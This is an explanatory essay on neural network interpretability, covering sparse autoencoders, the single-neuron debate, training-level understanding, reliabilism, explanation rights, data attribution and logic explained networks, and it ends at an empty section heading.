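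If a network stores features in this way, researchers can't find them by looking at its units and have to work out the directions instead. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Most of this work concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it.

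The method works as follows.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations h at one place in it, such as the residual stream after a certain layer.
2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature values, f = ReLU(Eh + e), where E is a table of weights and e a list of biases.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the features, as h′ = Df + d. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.
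4. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to minimise the squared distance between h and h′ plus λ times the sum of the feature values. The second term pushes most features to 0 on any given token.
5. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages in which a feature has its highest values and write a description of it.

In the two-unit example, the ideal autoencoder has three features with the directions A, B and C. When A is present alone, the feature readings are 1, 0 and 0, which rebuild the activations exactly. When A and B occur together, the simple readings of 0.5 and 0.5 rebuild the activations at only half their proper size. A fourth feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would fix this with a smaller penalty, because one combined feature at strength 1 adds λ, while A and B at full strength add 2λ. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder may therefore learn a feature for the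 pair even if the network treats them as separate.

Researchers also choose the number of features. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes this number as a knob for resolution, since a small set of features gives a coarse view of the model and a larger set gives a more refined one. The company found that artificially activating a feature changed the model's behaviour predictably, and that the features were largely the same across different models. This is good evidence that many features aren't just artefacts of the method, but it doesn't show how many there are.

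Autoencoders also miss a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the LessWrong forum, Bushnaq (2024) considered replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. With the best autoencoders of the time, next-token prediction usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a decision through several layers takes several autoencoders at once, which could worsen the loss of performance.

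Published scores often looked much better than this because of how researchers calculated them. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 if someone sets the layer's activations to zero. An autoencoder that gives a loss of 2.4 has "recovered" 95% of the difference, but an increase of 0.4 is large for a good language model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the point seemed true but that loss is hard to convert into computing power, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

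A readable set of features can also come from a network that has learned nothing. In 2009 researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. They had not corrected for the number of statistical comparisons they made. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem, because sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One possible reason is that text already has a lot of structure, and even a network with random weights preserves much of it. A label such as "legal language" then correctly describes when a feature is active, but isn't evidence that the feature came from training. To identify what training added, researchers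 have to run the same method on a network with random weights and compare the results.

Another reason for doubt is that the second network may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as those a sparse autoencoder produces. They used the neurons directly to trace which parts of a model affect its output.

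### The dispute about single neurons

Estimates of how many neurons people can understand vary widely. According to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of a language model's neurons, and for 60% after Anthropic changed the activation function, though the change may have hidden other features. Two projects from 2023 gave far lower figures. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

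Both figures come from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and helped to establish the older view. He now thinks that he and others misread the original examples. According to the digest *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars have in common. In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, where it was stored for later layers to use. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination.

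He also tested this more directly by retraining Inception v1. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things together. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, he found that smaller networks instead used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with the same size and training data that used architectural improvements researchers have since developed for other reasons. This is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for Inception v1, but it covers only one image network.

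For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He admits that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. For example, one neuron started training as a detector of the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a person who saw only the final neuron might say it has two jobs. Cammarata cares more about why things share a neuron than about the exact percentages.

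In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe more of the method. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by these parts. Most neurons had only one group of activations, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

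Finally, AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a separate model used these to predict when each neuron would be active. The model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. Where activations were strong, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

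The usual evidence for polysemantic neurons comes from the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what each neuron contributes. In a language model, a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. They translate that list into words with a tool called the J-lens. *J-space, open models*, an informal and largely AI-written page by Elie, explains the measurement behind it. Researchers slightly change the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average over many texts. The result shows which tokens a given addition makes more likely.

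One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely, both in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it mix computer security with the Bible, and an automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention John, but its effect on the output is the same in both passages. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to most other layers. However, their measure treats "John" as one concept although the two Johns are unrelated, so it is better evidence that neurons have consistent effects than that they represent single ideas.

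The older theory may still be right about other parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) believes, based partly on toy models, that superposition occurs in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much noise. This fits the example with ears and whiskers, where mixing features did no harm until the units applied ReLU. If so, sparse autoencoders would still be useful in the residual stream, even if the features in neurons don't need to be separated.

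Other researchers doubt that Cammarata's result changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Cammarata says that some people have taken the claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

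*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) offers the most useful criticism so far. It measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within the 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of standard models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when the count includes the part that processes every token. Under Goodfire's rule, it then keeps about 18% of its active neurons, up from 7.8%.

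Søgaard's hypothesis about size predicts this difficulty. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a clear one-line description, reading 286,000 of them at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break, and would cover the processing of only one token. There is now fairly good evidence that most neurons have a consistent role, at least when they activate strongly. But understanding neurons one at a time doesn't enable people to follow the network's decisions.

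In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters recalls that an original purpose of interpretability research was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside the training data. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that matter most for this purpose. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their descriptions were good enough that new text written from them activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

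### Features that have no human name

Even a neuron with a single function can lack a name, because people only coin words for things they have reason to talk about. Momentum, which Søgaard uses to defend hidden variables, had no name until physicists needed one. Networks trained without human examples are an obvious place to look for unnamed features. The chess system AlphaZero, for example, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, so nothing tied its features to the vocabulary of chess books.

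*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and tests whether people can learn them. Four top grandmasters studied chess positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. This suggests that AlphaZero has learned at least some things that people don't yet know but can learn. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, as people learn much of chess, without first needing words for them.

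Only four players took part, and all of them had spent their lives on chess. A better score also doesn't prove that a player has learned the same concept as AlphaZero, since a different idea might lead to the same moves in those positions. A grandmaster who has learned to recognise positions where the concept applies may still be unable to explain it to anyone else. The same problem would seriously limit a formula meant to justify a decision to a patient or a loan applicant.

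Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines have different concepts, so understanding a model is partly a problem of communication. They propose creating new words for the concepts the two don't share. These words should be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to carry precise information. To show that this can work, they taught language models one new word that controls answer length and another that makes answers more varied.

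Both of these words stand for things that people could already describe. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn a word for a human idea, but for an explanation, people would have to learn a word for one of the model's ideas. The AlphaZero study comes closer to this. New words would also slow readers down, and a definition by example would probably take longer to learn than a written one.

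### What a name leaves out

A feature's name describes when the feature is active, or sometimes what it adds, but not how the rest of the network uses it. In the first XOR network, both hidden units have good names, "how many inputs are on" for h1 and "both are on" for h2. The output h1 − 2 × h2 is XOR. If the output were h1 − h2, the network would compute OR, because (1,1) would give 2 − 1 = 1. The hidden units and their names would be the same in both networks, which differ only in the output weight on h2.

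In a language model, thousands of such weights can affect one answer. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until many neurons are altered. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so people can interpret them individually, but a list of these concepts doesn't explain how the neurons produce the answer together. A logic layer is easier to explain in this respect because its formula shows how the named features combine, though its labels may still be wrong.

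Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey mainly cites urgency, so the change is not evidence that a full breakdown is impossible.

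A partial understanding of neurons can be enough for some practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

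## If the training was sound, are the decisions explained?

Engineers know much more about how they trained a network than about what its neurons do afterwards. They can give good reasons for their choice of training data, loss function and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, but those reasons don't explain the network's decisions. For example, a hospital could tell a patient that its X-ray network learned from a million diagnosed scans by a standard method and is right 98% of the time, but this wouldn't explain why the network classified the patient's scan as diseased.

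That reply explains why the engineers used this training method and why anyone should trust the resulting network, but the patient asked why the network gave this output for this scan. Answering one question may not answer the other. A carelessly trained network may still be accurate, and a person can explain exactly why a tiny network gave a wrong answer.

### What the training procedure justifies

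Training tries to make the average loss on the training examples small:

L(θ) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Here θ stands for all the parameters, n is the number of examples, and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The gradient is the list of slopes of L, one for each parameter. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number η, the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameter. For small steps, this changes the average loss by about −η × (the sum of the squared slopes). A sum of squares is never negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss unless all the slopes are already zero. This is the main reason for using gradient descent, and it holds for any number of parameters. Estimating the slopes from small batches of examples takes less computation per step but makes each step less exact.

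The guarantee covers only small steps, so training can end with parameters that no small step improves, even though much better ones exist farther away. It also doesn't cover how the network computes its outputs, since networks that compute the same outputs in different ways have the same loss.

A low training loss may just mean that the network has memorised the examples. Engineers therefore hold some cases out of training and test the network on those. Suppose it gets 200 of 10,000 held-out cases wrong, an error rate of 2%. The usual 95% margin of error is

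1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.27 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 1.73% and 2.27%. This is strong evidence, provided that future cases come from the same source as the test cases and that nobody used the test cases to choose between networks. If the hospital buys a different scanner, the margin no longer applies.

The error rate is also an average. If 100 of the 10,000 patients have a rare condition and 50 of the 200 errors fall on them, the network is wrong half the time for these patients and about 1.5% of the time for everyone else. The test doesn't explain any single output either. Two networks could each make 200 errors without sharing any. They would then disagree about 400 patients but have the same error rate.

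### Two rules with the same training loss

A network can get every training and test case right without anyone knowing what its decisions are based on. For example, an X-ray network might have only two inputs, A and B. A is 1 if the scan shows a shadow on the lung, and B is 1 if it has a certain hospital's stamp in the corner. In the training data, that hospital sent all the diseased patients and no healthy ones, so A and B are always equal.

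| A (shadow) | B (stamp) | Training data | "Follow A" | "Follow B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | healthy | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | diseased | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no such cases | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no such cases | 0 | 1 |

The rules "follow A", "follow B", "A and B" and "A or B" all have zero loss. A and B would also agree in held-out cases from the same source, so all four rules would get a perfect test score.

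Gradient descent can produce either of the first two rules. Suppose the network outputs uA + vB, counts anything above 0.5 as diseased, and is trained with squared error as the loss. The healthy cases don't affect the weights, because both inputs are 0. For the diseased cases, the slope of the loss is 2(u + v − 1) for both u and v. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant.

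Suppose the random start is u = 0.1 and v = 0. The slope is −1.8, and subtracting a quarter of it adds 0.45 to each weight, giving u = 0.55 and v = 0.45. Training ends after this step because u + v is 1 and the loss is 0. The output is 0.55 (diseased) for a new patient with a shadow and no stamp, and 0.45 (healthy) for one with a stamp and no shadow, so this network follows A. If the random start is u = 0 and v = 0.1 instead, the same step gives u = 0.45 and v = 0.55, and the network follows B.

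Any argument for the training method supports both networks equally, since the data, the loss and the algorithm are the same. We can tell that "follow A" is the better medical rule because we know about lungs and stamps, but the loss function doesn't include that knowledge. The two networks also need different explanations even when they agree. For a patient with both a shadow and a stamp, both correctly output "diseased", but removing the stamp would change only one network's output.

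Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls a similar example with real images from Ribeiro and colleagues. A classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background, so it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf. Logic layers can have the same problem in the form of reasoning shortcuts, where the rules are right but the concepts stand for the wrong things.

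### Is training the right level of understanding?

Some researchers think people should try to understand how a trained network came about instead of asking what its parts do. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the best case for this. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. An ordinary course teaches students what those lines do, and engineers can reuse the ideas for new tasks. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can satisfactorily explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

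Lillicrap and Kording's main argument is about compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, despite centuries of instruction books, and they suspect that none exists. However many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones would still improve their play a lot. Recognising objects may be similar, because much of what people know about the world consists of unrelated facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from a general principle. A network that recognises balloons has to store such facts somewhere, so a short description of its weights would have to leave most of them out. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could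 not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the smaller versions were not readable.

They also answer the objection from physics that a network might have a simple summary, just as temperature and pressure describe a gas well despite it having far too many atoms to track. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have only a short memory, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Something similar seems true of the units in a trained network.

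The argument began as advice to neuroscientists. Lillicrap and Kording encourage them to study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain optimises cost functions, the equivalent of a network's loss, and that these differ between brain regions and change as a person develops.

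Understanding the training can explain why networks recognise cats at all, why a new loss function changes what they learn, and why every network trained on the same photographs has the same weakness with snow. In the shadow and stamp example, it also shows that the random starting weights determine which rule the network follows, which the finished weights alone wouldn't reveal. But it doesn't tell us which rule that is, so someone who knows the code and the data but not the starting weights can't predict what the network will output for a patient with a shadow and no stamp.

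Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that they cannot explain how a network classifies a particular image. They argue for studying training because it offers the best understanding available "for the moment". They allow that someone may one day find a useful intermediate description, or prove that none is possible. The recent work on neurons is a step towards such a description, but 286,000 active neurons for one token is not compact.

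The approach is also harder to apply to brains. *Beyond the reducing valve* describes a research programme that builds networks with different objectives, architectures, learning rules and training data, and compares them with measurements of the brain. A large comparison found that networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. If many combinations lead to similar results, a good match is weak evidence for any one of them. Engineers don't have this problem with their own networks, because they know which combination they used.

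### Relying on a network without an explanation

A hospital may not need to know how a network reaches its outputs if the hospital has good evidence that they are right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, develop a version of this view called computational reliabilism. They accept that no person can check every step of a large computation and look for other reasons to believe its results.

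The view builds on the philosopher Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. In the same way, Durán and Formanek argue, a scientist is justified in believing the result of a reliable computer simulation without having followed the calculation. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

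- verification, which checks that the program solves the intended equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result;
- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

Goldman requires a process to be reliable, but doesn't require anyone to know that it is. Durán and Formanek are stricter. They also want researchers to have reasons for trusting the checks, but admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

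Their account concerns simulations, although Durán has since extended it to a broader range of algorithms. It fits trained networks less well in one respect. A climate simulation starts from equations that scientists have reasons to believe, so verification can compare the program with those equations. Engineers can check that an X-ray network's software multiplies and adds correctly, but they have no independent theory of how pixels relate to disease to compare it with. Trust in the network therefore has to depend more on validation and robustness. Training the shadow and stamp network several times from different random starts would reveal the problem only if someone thought to test it on scans where the two features conflict.

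Medicine offers good support for relying on tested results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations, however, have misled doctors. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Insisting on an explanation can also lead to deaths. If an unexplained network misdiagnoses 2% of patients and a readable one misdiagnoses 4%, choosing the readable one means 200 more misdiagnoses per 10,000 patients.

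This is a strong argument for testing, but a good record doesn't show how bad the rare errors are. Durán discusses this objection, which comes from the philosopher Humphreys. For example, a face recognition program that has always identified the right suspect might then place an innocent person at a crime scene. One error barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough that people should stop considering the program reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the checks behind the claim of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. On this view, users should decide in advance what would make them suspend or revise their trust.

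The first Ariane 5 rocket shows how this can happen. Its guidance software reused code that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and a number for its horizontal velocity became too large for the 16 bits that the code reserved for it. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Checking the old code against the new flight path would have caught the error, so Durán's reply is reasonable here. But engineers could work out which check was missing because they could read the code. It is much harder to know which checks to run on a network that nobody understands.

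Reliable predictions also don't explain the thing predicted. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, discusses a 2021 weather forecast by Weyn and colleagues, who combined 32 networks and came close to one of the best conventional forecasts using almost no knowledge of meteorology. According to Beisbart, to understand why a thunderstorm occurred, a person must have a largely correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and be able to draw conclusions from it, such as what would have happened in slightly different conditions. The networks might contain such an explanation, but scientists usually don't know whether they do, so they can't accept or use it. Beisbart is writing about understanding the weather rather than the network, but the same requirements seem sensible for explaining a network's decision, and a low error rate meets none of them. He allows that scientists can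 use networks as tools in a longer investigation that ends in an explanation.

### What people affected by a decision may be owed

A doctor choosing between two diagnostic tools may care mostly about their error rates, but someone who has been refused a loan may need to know why. If the bank's file lists the wrong income, the applicant can't point out the mistake without knowing that income was the reason, and it doesn't help to hear that the model is right 98% of the time. Zerilli similarly notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people may need to know how a decision about them was reached so that they can challenge it.

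In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) give respect for people's dignity and autonomy as one of three reasons for wanting explanations. People fear ending up like the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who can neither understand nor influence the decisions of a faceless bureaucracy. Research on legal procedures gives this concern some support. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people may accept a proceeding as fair even when they lose, if they are treated with respect. Selbst and Barocas think explanation is clearly valuable for its own sake, but they leave the argument from dignity to others. They also point out that this value doesn't automatically outweigh accuracy or settle what kind of explanation people should get.

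Explanations also help people act. A bank could tell an applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval, such as an income $3,000 higher. But Selbst and Barocas object that this takes the bank's rules for granted and makes the applicant responsible for adapting to them.

Their most important reason is that an explanation lets people criticize a rule. They describe a study by Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because they went to hospital earlier and received faster, more focused treatment. The rule was sound for predicting who would survive under the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed less care could have killed people. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule. A test designed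 to detect the danger might also have revealed it, but someone would first have had to suspect it.

Being able to read a rule is sometimes not enough to explain a decision. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if people can't follow it even with full access, and nonintuitive if they can follow it but can't see why its rules make sense. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to people whose phone batteries are often nearly empty. Anyone can follow this rule, but few could say whether it is a fair basis for a decision. A logic layer can at best solve inscrutability.

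For nonintuitive rules, Selbst and Barocas want companies to document how they developed a model, including the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. An affected person may therefore be owed this history as well as the rule, because it helps show whether the rule is justified. But the history can't replace the rule, because an applicant who hears only about the bank's careful development process still doesn't know what to dispute.

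How much explanation people are owed probably depends on what the system does. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews arguments from both sides and finds a convincing case against black-box algorithms that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This seems right, because a doctor who makes the final decision can give the patient other grounds for it, such as symptoms and further tests.

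### Tracing a decision back to the training data

Tracing a decision to the training examples that led to it might explain the decision in more detail. This is difficult for large networks, which are usually training-opaque, partly because the effect of an example depends on when the network sees it.

A network with one weight w is enough to show this. Its output is w, and again anything above 0.5 counts as diseased. It learns from two patients who look identical on the scan, one diseased (target 1) and one healthy (target 0). With squared error and the same quarter step as before, each patient moves w halfway towards their target. Starting from w = 0.5:

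| Order | After the first patient | After the second patient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| diseased, then healthy | 0.75 | 0.375 | healthy |
| healthy, then diseased | 0.25 | 0.625 | diseased |

The data, the starting weight and the algorithm are the same, but the decisions are opposite. Training on the diseased patient raises w by 0.25 in the first case and by 0.375 in the second, so how much this patient matters depends on the order. A model that only calculated the share of diseased patients would get 0.5 in either order.

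Engineers could record every change to a network's parameters during training, but the record would be enormous. Training a network with a million parameters for 100,000 steps involves 100 billion changes.

Data attribution methods summarise this history by estimating how an output would have changed without certain examples. They give each training example an importance, normally 1, and calculate how fast the output changes as that importance changes. In the first order above, these rates are 0.125 for the diseased patient and −0.375 for the healthy one. Removing the diseased patient should lower w from 0.375 to 0.25, and removing the healthy one should raise it to 0.75. Both predictions are exact. Removing both patients should give 0.375 − 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.625, but the true value is the starting weight, 0.5. The estimates get worse as more examples are removed, because each example's effect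 depends on the others.

Older methods could only approximate these rates for deep networks, and did so poorly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) argue in *MAGIC* that part of the problem is that training twice on the same data can give two different networks, and the data cannot explain the difference. They therefore fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and calculate the rates exactly by working backwards through the entire training run.

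To test the method, they removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained the network, and compared the predicted losses on test cases with the actual ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means a perfect ordering, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97 when they removed 1% of its fine-tuning data, while older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed as much as 20%.

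This is a major improvement, but analysing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the whole network. The method also needs the original starting point and training order, so it can't recover the history of a network whose makers didn't record them. And it only works if small changes in the data have smooth effects, so some training procedures have to be adjusted first.

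Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to reduce the computation needed to analyse many outputs. One backward run can measure a weighted mixture of outputs as easily as a single output, so they measure a few well-chosen mixtures and estimate the individual outputs from those. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the exact method takes 500 runs and reaches a correlation of 0.91. Their best method reaches 0.34 with 50 runs and 0.45 with 100. On a small language model, 50 runs give 0.39, compared with more than 0.99 for the exact method. These correlations are higher than those of the other methods they tried with the same amount of computation, but still too low to support a claim about why a particular person got a particular decision. The language model analysis also covers only the 2,048 examples used in fine-tuning, not what the model learned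 before that.

Even perfect data attribution would not reveal which rule a network follows. In the shadow and stamp example, only the diseased patients affect the weights. For a new patient with a shadow and no stamp, the diseased patients raise the output by 0.45 in both networks. One network outputs 0.55 and the other 0.45, so their decisions are opposite even though the training data had the same influence on both outputs. To find out which feature a network relies on, someone has to examine its weights or change one feature at a time and see how the output changes.

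## How does a logic layer over named concepts produce an explanation?

A network's computation is easier to examine if part of the network works with properties that people have names for. Many designs therefore use two networks. A concept network turns the raw input, such as the pixels of a bird photograph, into concept values between 0 and 1, for example 0.97 for "has a yellow forehead" and 0.04 for "has a white belly". A class network then uses these values to decide the bird's species. Researchers call the combination a concept bottleneck model because the class network receives only the concept values.

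Many explanations of such models only rank the concepts by importance, which doesn't show how the class network combines them. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) proposed class networks that also yield a formula for each class. A Logic Explained Network, or LEN, has ordinary weights and activation functions and learns by gradient descent. Its inputs must be concepts, and its training favours using only a few of them, which keeps the formulas short.

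A LEN can classify patients directly if their medical records already consist of yes-or-no facts. To classify images, it needs a concept network in front of it. It can also learn to copy the outputs of another network, and its formula is then a post hoc explanation of that network.

Ciravegna and colleagues use logic because a formula is unambiguous, people can test it on new cases like any other classifier, and formulas for single cases are easy to combine. If "nose and lips" explains why one photo shows a human, and "feet and hair and ears" explains another photo taken from behind, an OR joins them into a description that covers both. A formula can also expose a flaw in the training data, such as when it defines a wolf as "snow and tree", but only if somebody included snow among the concepts.

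### From weights to a formula

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe a LEN whose first layer decides which concepts matter for each class. A small example is enough to follow the whole procedure. Suppose a concept network reads X-rays and outputs three concepts: a shadow on the lung, fluid around the lung, and the stamp of a screening clinic. The class is "diseased". The layer has a single unit with weights 3, 2.8 and −0.5 and bias −2.27, and the output is "diseased" if the unit's sum is above 0. (Real networks have more units, further layers, and a separate copy of this first layer for each class.)

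1. Each concept gets a score γ, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights that lead out of it. With one unit, the scores are 3, 2.8 and 0.5.
2. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of concept j is αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / (exp(γ₁/τ) + exp(γ₂/τ) + exp(γ₃/τ)), where τ is a number called the temperature. With τ = 1, the shares are 0.53, 0.43 and 0.04.
3. Dividing each share by the largest one gives the relevances, which are about 1, 0.82 and 0.08.
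4. The layer multiplies each concept value by its relevance before applying the weights. The unit therefore computes about 3 × shadow + 2.29 × fluid − 0.04 × stamp − 2.27.
5. For the formula, a program keeps only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, which here means the shadow and the fluid. It also rounds the concept values to 0 or 1.
6. The program runs the network on a set of examples and records the kept concepts and the output for each one. The result is a truth table of observed cases.
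7. Each row with output 1 becomes an AND, and an OR joins the ANDs.
8. A standard algorithm, Quine–McCluskey, simplifies the formula.

The table for 1,000 patients might look like this:

| Shadow | Fluid | Patients | Output "diseased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 45 |
| 0 | 0 | 850 | 0 |

Three rows contain patients with the output "diseased", so the formula is (shadow and fluid) or (shadow and not fluid) or (not shadow and fluid), which simplifies to "shadow or fluid". In practice, the program ranks the ANDs by how many examples they cover, then adds them one by one until the formula's accuracy on separate validation data stops improving. The final formula may therefore omit rare combinations.

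The temperature τ controls how many concepts the layer keeps. A relevance of 0.5 corresponds to a score 0.69 × τ below the highest, because exp(−0.69) is about 0.5. With τ = 1, the layer keeps the fluid, whose score is 0.2 below the shadow's, and drops the stamp, whose score is 2.5 below. With τ = 5, the value Barbiero and colleagues used for two of their datasets, scores could be up to about 3.5 below the highest, so the layer would keep all three concepts. With τ = 0.2, it would keep only the shadow.

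The layer gets its name from a penalty that applies during training. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

H = −(α₁ ln α₁ + α₂ ln α₂ + α₃ ln α₃)

The entropy is 0 if one concept has the whole share and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if the three have equal shares. In the example it is 0.84. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the entropy summed over all classes. Because the shares add up to 1, a concept can gain relevance only if others lose some.

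A more common way to make a network use fewer inputs is to penalise the absolute size of its weights. Barbiero and colleagues compared this with the entropy penalty on a toy problem with four inputs, in which one class was the XOR of the first two. The weight penalty left the third input with a relevance of about 0.99 for this class, although the class doesn't depend on it. The entropy penalty reduced the relevance of unneeded inputs to almost zero, and the extracted formulas matched the true rules.

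### How the formula and the network can differ

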